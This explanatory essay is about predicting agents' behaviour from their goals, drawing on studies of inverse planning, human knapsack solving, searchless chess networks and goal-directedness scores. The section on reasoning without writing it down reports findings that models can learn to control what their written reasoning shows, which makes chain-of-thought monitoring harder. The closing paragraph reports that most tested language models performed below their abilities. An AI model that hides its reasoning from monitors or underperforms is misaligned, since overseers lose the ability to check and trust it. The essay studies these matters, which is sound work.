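In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people animations of a figure moving around obstacles towards one of several marked points, and asked which point it was heading for. They compared the answers with those of a model in which the figure usually takes a step that shortens its route. The model works backwards from the steps to the likely goal, hence the name inverse planning.

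Suppose a woman is walking along a street with a bakery at one end and a chemist at the other, and an observer thinks both are equally likely destinations. If people step towards their goal 80 per cent of the time, one step towards the bakery raises the probability that she is going there to 80 per cent, and a second raises it to 94 per cent. The observer is then much surer of where she will end up than of her next step, which will be towards the bakery with a probability of only 76 per cent.

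This takes little computation in a small world. The model needs the distance from every position to every possible goal, which it can find by working backwards from each goal. On a grid of 100 squares with three goals, that is 300 distances.

According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, inverse planning models can closely match how observers infer other people's beliefs, preferences, costs and habits, and one observed action can be enough to change an observer's mind. This is good evidence about how observers reason but weaker evidence that goals predict behaviour, because a model that matches observers also reproduces their mistakes. In the animations that observers watched, the experimenters chose the figure's path, so the figure had no real goal to check the observers' inferences against.

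People also make detours and walk into dead ends, which a model of near-perfect walkers handles badly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2020) therefore models an agent that plans a limited number of steps, acts, and then plans again. An observer with this model can recognise a goal even when the attempt fails. But the observer has to simulate the agent's search, so predicting from the goal saves less computation.

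### People packing a knapsack

Walking to a shop is easy, but packing the most valuable load under a weight limit, as the agent with a 10 kg limit must do, is NP-hard in general. Several experiments have tested people on this task. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* describes one in which participants chose from sets of 10 to 12 items on a screen that added up the weight and value of each load they tried. They had five minutes per problem and earned more the closer their load came to the best one.

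With 12 items there are 4,096 combinations, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. A person who tried a new combination every two seconds for the full five minutes would try 150.

*How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (Murawski and Bossaerts, 2016) found that people did worse on packing problems that are harder for computers. One way to grade a problem's difficulty is to count how many items someone has to pack by hand before the greedy algorithm, which takes the most valuable item per kilogram, can complete the best load. The 10 kg example has a grade of 1. If the greedy algorithm starts with an empty bag, it takes the 6 kg item and the load is worth £12. If someone packs a 5 kg item first, the algorithm adds the other 5 kg item and the load is worth £18.

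Only a minority of Murawski and Bossaerts's participants found the best load. A predictor who calculated the best load and forecast that everyone would choose it would therefore have been wrong about most of them. The calculation takes very little computation, but most participants couldn't do it.

Those who found the best load often did so quickly, but appeared not to realise it was the best. This makes sense, because the screen shows a load's value but not whether a better one exists.

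Participants also earned more on the harder instances, even though fewer of them found the best load. This may be because hard instances tend to have many loads worth almost as much as the best one. If so, a predictor can forecast the value of someone's load much better than it can forecast the contents.

More effort doesn't necessarily bring people closer to the optimum. Murawski and Bossaerts found that participants kept working long after further effort had stopped helping. In *Not so smart?*, participants attempted each of eight instances twice, with four minutes per attempt, and weren't told whether they were right. Those who had taken stimulants put in more effort, but of lower quality.

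A predictor may be able to tell in advance when people will miss the optimum. In a variant of the task, people only have to say whether any load within the weight limit is worth at least a target amount. If the target is low, almost any sensible load meets it, and if it is very high, clearly none does. The hard cases are in between, and a computer can identify them from the numbers alone. In 2021 Juan Pablo Franco and colleagues found that people did worse on these cases. *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* used the same measure of difficulty in a brain-scanning study. Its 20 participants each judged 56 instances, with 22 seconds to work on each.

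Language models show a similar pattern. Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested a family of open models of different sizes on four kinds of arithmetic and algorithmic problem. A model's chance of solving an instance fell roughly exponentially with the size of the instance. If each extra item multiplies the chance by 0.9, for example, the model solves about 35 per cent of instances with 10 items, 12 per cent with 20 and 4 per cent with 30. The chance fell more slowly with instance size for larger models, though each increase in model size helped less than the one before.

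The models in this study derive from DeepSeek-R1, which came out in early 2025, and current models are much stronger. But someone predicting an agent's results can still use the shape of the curve by testing the agent on small instances, fitting the curve, and estimating how often the agent will reach the optimum on larger ones.

### Strong chess moves without a search

Deep Blue relied on search, but in 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network that plays chess well without searching through any lines of play. They used Stockfish, a strong engine that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after each possible move in positions from 10 million games. The network learned to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To play, it makes one prediction for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

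*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that the 270-million-parameter network from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast chess) on the website Lichess, which is roughly grandmaster level.

The new title describes the result well, because Stockfish did the searching during training. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) likewise describes the work as distilling a search-based engine into a network. The result shows that a fixed, fairly small amount of computation per move can be enough to choose near-optimal moves in a game far too large to solve, but not that it would be enough without the earlier searches.

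Later networks from the Leela Chess Zero project, which are trained on self-play games, are also strong without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies one with 15 layers. The network chose each move in a single pass and won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. Five games are too few to measure its strength precisely. A player rated 2500, the usual threshold for a grandmaster, would be expected to score 91 per cent against someone rated 2100.

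*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes a position where a network predicted the result rather than the moves. The position involves a fortress, a defence set up by the weaker side that the stronger side can't break. The network found the only move that held the draw and evaluated the position as drawn.

The strongest chess players are still engines that search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search, from a list of computer players. That gap implies that Stockfish would score about 77 per cent against Leela. These ratings come from a different pool of players, so we can't compare them with the rating of 2895. According to the same paper, no known language model had reached competition level by reasoning in words.

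### Whether the network looks ahead

A network that runs no explicit search might still compute future moves inside its layers. Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for this in an earlier Leela network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network keeps separate numbers for each square of the board, so they could alter the numbers for one square at a time and see how much the network's choice of move changed. In some positions, the squares that mattered most included the one the player would move a piece to a turn later.

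They also trained a simple program to predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 per cent of the time, though only in positions where the network rated a single line of play as best.

This is fairly strong evidence that the network works out some future moves, so "without search" should mean only that no program outside the network tries out moves. It is unclear how far ahead such networks look, and how much they rely on recognising familiar patterns instead. One could measure this with puzzles that require looking further and further ahead, such as the sets in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, which range from mate in one to mate in five. Mate in five takes nine moves, counting both sides, and each layer can only build on the ones before it.

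### Reasoning without writing it down

By writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, a language model can do more computation than one pass through its layers allows. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps, and calculates upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. A model can't solve a problem that needs a longer chain of steps than its limit unless it writes some of them down, and it may still fail on problems that need a shorter one.

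*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested how much it helps models to write out steps before answering. Three open models answered questions from five benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, science and programming. They could write up to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) in one condition and had to answer almost immediately in the other, with a cap of 32 tokens on most benchmarks. The researchers also assigned each benchmark a depth, the number of steps that must be done in sequence. Writing helped more on the deeper benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.66 between depth and gain across the 15 pairs of model and benchmark. This fits the theory, but the study used only five benchmarks, and the result depends on how the researchers judged their depth.

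Models are getting better at reasoning without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves with some changes in architecture and as a model's perplexity (its uncertainty about the next word) falls. So models that predict text better also tend to do more reasoning internally, as one would expect if Yudkowsky is right that predicting people's text demands hard thinking in few steps.

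A model that predicts a traveller's destination might reason from her goal, work through a shortened version of her planning, or recall a similar case. OpenAI's finding doesn't establish which of these the model does, and benchmarks of school mathematics and programming can't distinguish between them.

Models also become harder to predict when they reason internally, because an observer can no longer replay part of their search by reading their written steps. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning shows. It expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. Someone predicting such a model will have to rely more on its goal and its past behaviour.

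### What past choices reveal about new settings

Even a long record of an agent's behaviour may not be enough to predict its choice in new circumstances. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much such a record can reveal. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a model of the world and chooses the action with the highest expected score according to that model. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning its model is right about what each action does in the setting where the observer watched it. The observer knows the goal and sees the actions and their results, but not the model.

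In their example, a medical program chooses a treatment to make as many patients as possible healthy. We can call the two treatments A and B. The observer has these results for every 100 patients:

| | Good blood pressure, healthy | Good blood pressure, ill | Poor blood pressure, healthy | Poor blood pressure, ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Treatment B | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

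B makes 60 patients healthy and A only 40, so the program chooses B. Suppose every patient also takes a drug that gives them good blood pressure. We might expect the program to still choose B, since B worked for everyone with good blood pressure.

But the 60 patients who used to have poor blood pressure may differ in other ways, such as their general fitness, and nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good. The program must have some belief about this, but the record doesn't show it. We know only that the results for the other 40 patients won't change. So the program may believe that A would make anywhere from 20 to 80 patients healthy, and B anywhere from 40 to 100. Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the world that both fit the record exactly. In one, A makes 20 patients healthy and B makes 80, while in the other A makes 80 healthy and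 B makes 40.

An observer can rule out an action only if its best case is worse than another action's worst case. Let $z$ be the new condition (good blood pressure), and let $P_a$ be the probabilities in the record when the program takes action $a$. In this simple case, the observer can rule out action $b$ exactly when some other action $a$ satisfies

$$P_a(z, \text{healthy}) > P_b(z, \text{healthy}) + 1 - P_b(z)$$

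The last part, $1 - P_b(z)$, is the share of patients who didn't already meet the new condition. If 90 of every 100 patients already had good blood pressure, and A made 36 of those 90 healthy and B 72, then whatever happened to the other 10, A would make at most 46 of the 100 healthy and B at least 72, so we could be sure that the program wouldn't choose A.

If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, the condition can hold only when more than half of the patients already had good blood pressure. If only 40 in 100 did, even a treatment that always works for those 40 can't be shown to beat one that never works for them, because the other 60 could reverse the result.

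Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the agent knows something has changed but the observer has no information about how, the observer can't rule out any action, however long the record is. Records from several different settings narrow the possibilities.

Weakening the assumptions makes the predictions less precise. In the original example, the observer can say that B is at most 40 percentage points worse than A in the program's judgement. If the program's beliefs may differ from the record by a total variation distance of 0.1, this bound rises to 55 points. If the program pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the official measure at least 90 per cent of the time when the patient is officially healthy, the bound becomes 64 points. If nothing connects the program's goal to the official one, the observer cannot use the record to predict the program's next choice.

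The theorem by Richens and colleagues about general agents shows how to recover an agent's model of the world from its choices, but their observer can set the agent many goals and see what it does for each. An observer who can only watch the agent pursue one goal learns much less. So if an agent will accept test questions, a few well-chosen ones may reveal more than a long record of its behavior.

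### Scoring a supposed goal

Often the observer isn't sure of the agent's goal and wants to know how well a proposed goal explains its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose a score for this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). For each level of success at the goal, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the agent beyond the goal and how well the agent pursues it. They then pick the level that best predicts what the agent did, and the score is how much better that prediction is than random guessing.

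In their example, a mouse goes left or right to find cheese. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model that assumes the mouse is seeking cheese gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the average natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50. For a random guess the average is −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19, and a mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69. Over 20 moves, a score of 0.19 means the mouse's moves are about 47 times as likely under the cheese-seeking model as under random guessing.

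The score is zero if the agent's actions can't affect the goal. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it, because its moves are just as predictable from the goal.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score on a simulated grid of 40 squares, with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards it. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the target from one square to four and let the agent act optimally each time. The score for the true goal fell as the target grew, because more kinds of behaviour would have done well. But when they used a program to find the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the true goal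 did.

This is a problem for anyone who uses the score to discover what an agent wants. The narrower goal predicts well until something blocks the nearest squares. Then only the true goal predicts that the agent will go to the other squares.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such scores can't be objective because they depend on how the observer describes the agent and its goal. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a way to pursue cheese as any other, so the score can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. They also ask whether the mouse's goal is to get this piece of cheese, to get any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. When two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, so a model of a single agent in a passive world no longer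 fits. The computation needed to solve the two-mouse version as a game grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

MacDermott and colleagues accept part of this, noting that any agent that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it did. The score also depends on how finely the observer records the moves. A mouse that always takes the single best direction scores 0.69 if the recorded options are left and right, and 1.39 if they are north, south, east and west.

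The critique is convincing against using a single number to measure how much an agent pursues goals. It matters less to a predictor, who starts with a question such as "will the cheese be gone by morning?" and so knows which variables to measure. The predictor can then compare how well two goals fit the same record. If they fit equally well, as "go left" and "go to the cheese" do when the cheese is always on the left, the predictor should move the cheese and watch again.

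### When a prediction fails

If an agent doesn't do what its goal seemed to imply, the predictor may have made one of several mistakes:

| Mistake | How it shows in the record | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | The agent misses in easy cases too, usually in the same direction | Score other goals on the same record |
| Wrong beliefs | Its choice would have been best if the world were as it thought, and it changes after new information | Tell it the fact it seems to lack |
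| Wrong feasible set | It never takes the predicted option, however much better that becomes, and does well among the others | Look for a rule, cost or missing skill that blocks the option |
| Limited computation | It succeeds on small instances and misses on large ones | Give it more time or a smaller instance |
| Ties or near-ties | It gets almost exactly the predicted score with a different option | Compare the two options' scores |

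The last row is worth checking first because it requires only the predictor's own calculations. If the option the agent chose scores almost as well as the predicted one, the predictor forecast the score correctly, but the goal did not determine which option the agent would choose.

If the gap in score is large, showing the agent the predicted option is often the most informative step. An agent that failed to find it will usually switch, as John did when Mary pointed out that he could afford a car. A participant in a knapsack experiment who was shown a better load could see at once that it was worth more. An agent that can't take the option can usually say what stops it, and one with different beliefs will expect the option to turn out badly. An agent that understands the option, believes it would work, and still prefers its own choice probably has a different goal.

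Asking the agent doesn't work if it can't answer or has a reason to mislead, and its choices alone may then fit two explanations. Suppose a driver always avoids a bridge. She may think it is closed, or she may know it is open but dislike heights. Both explanations predict the same route every day. They predict different behavior when she has to cross another high bridge, or when she sees other cars using this one.

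Limited computation can also look like a wrong goal. Someone who packs by value per kilogram will keep leaving behind heavy items that belong in the best load, as if they disliked heavy things. Their choices on very small packing problems will show whether they do, because if two items fit together and they still refuse the heavy one, limited computation can't be the reason.

An agent may also be able to reach the optimum but fall short because it doesn't use its full ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) separates ability from effort by testing a model on the parts of a task, estimating from those results how well it could do on the whole task, and comparing that estimate with how well it actually does. Most of the models tested did worse than their abilities allowed. Predictions based only on such a model's goal and abilities would therefore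 be too optimistic, but they can be corrected by measuring the shortfall on a few similar tasks.
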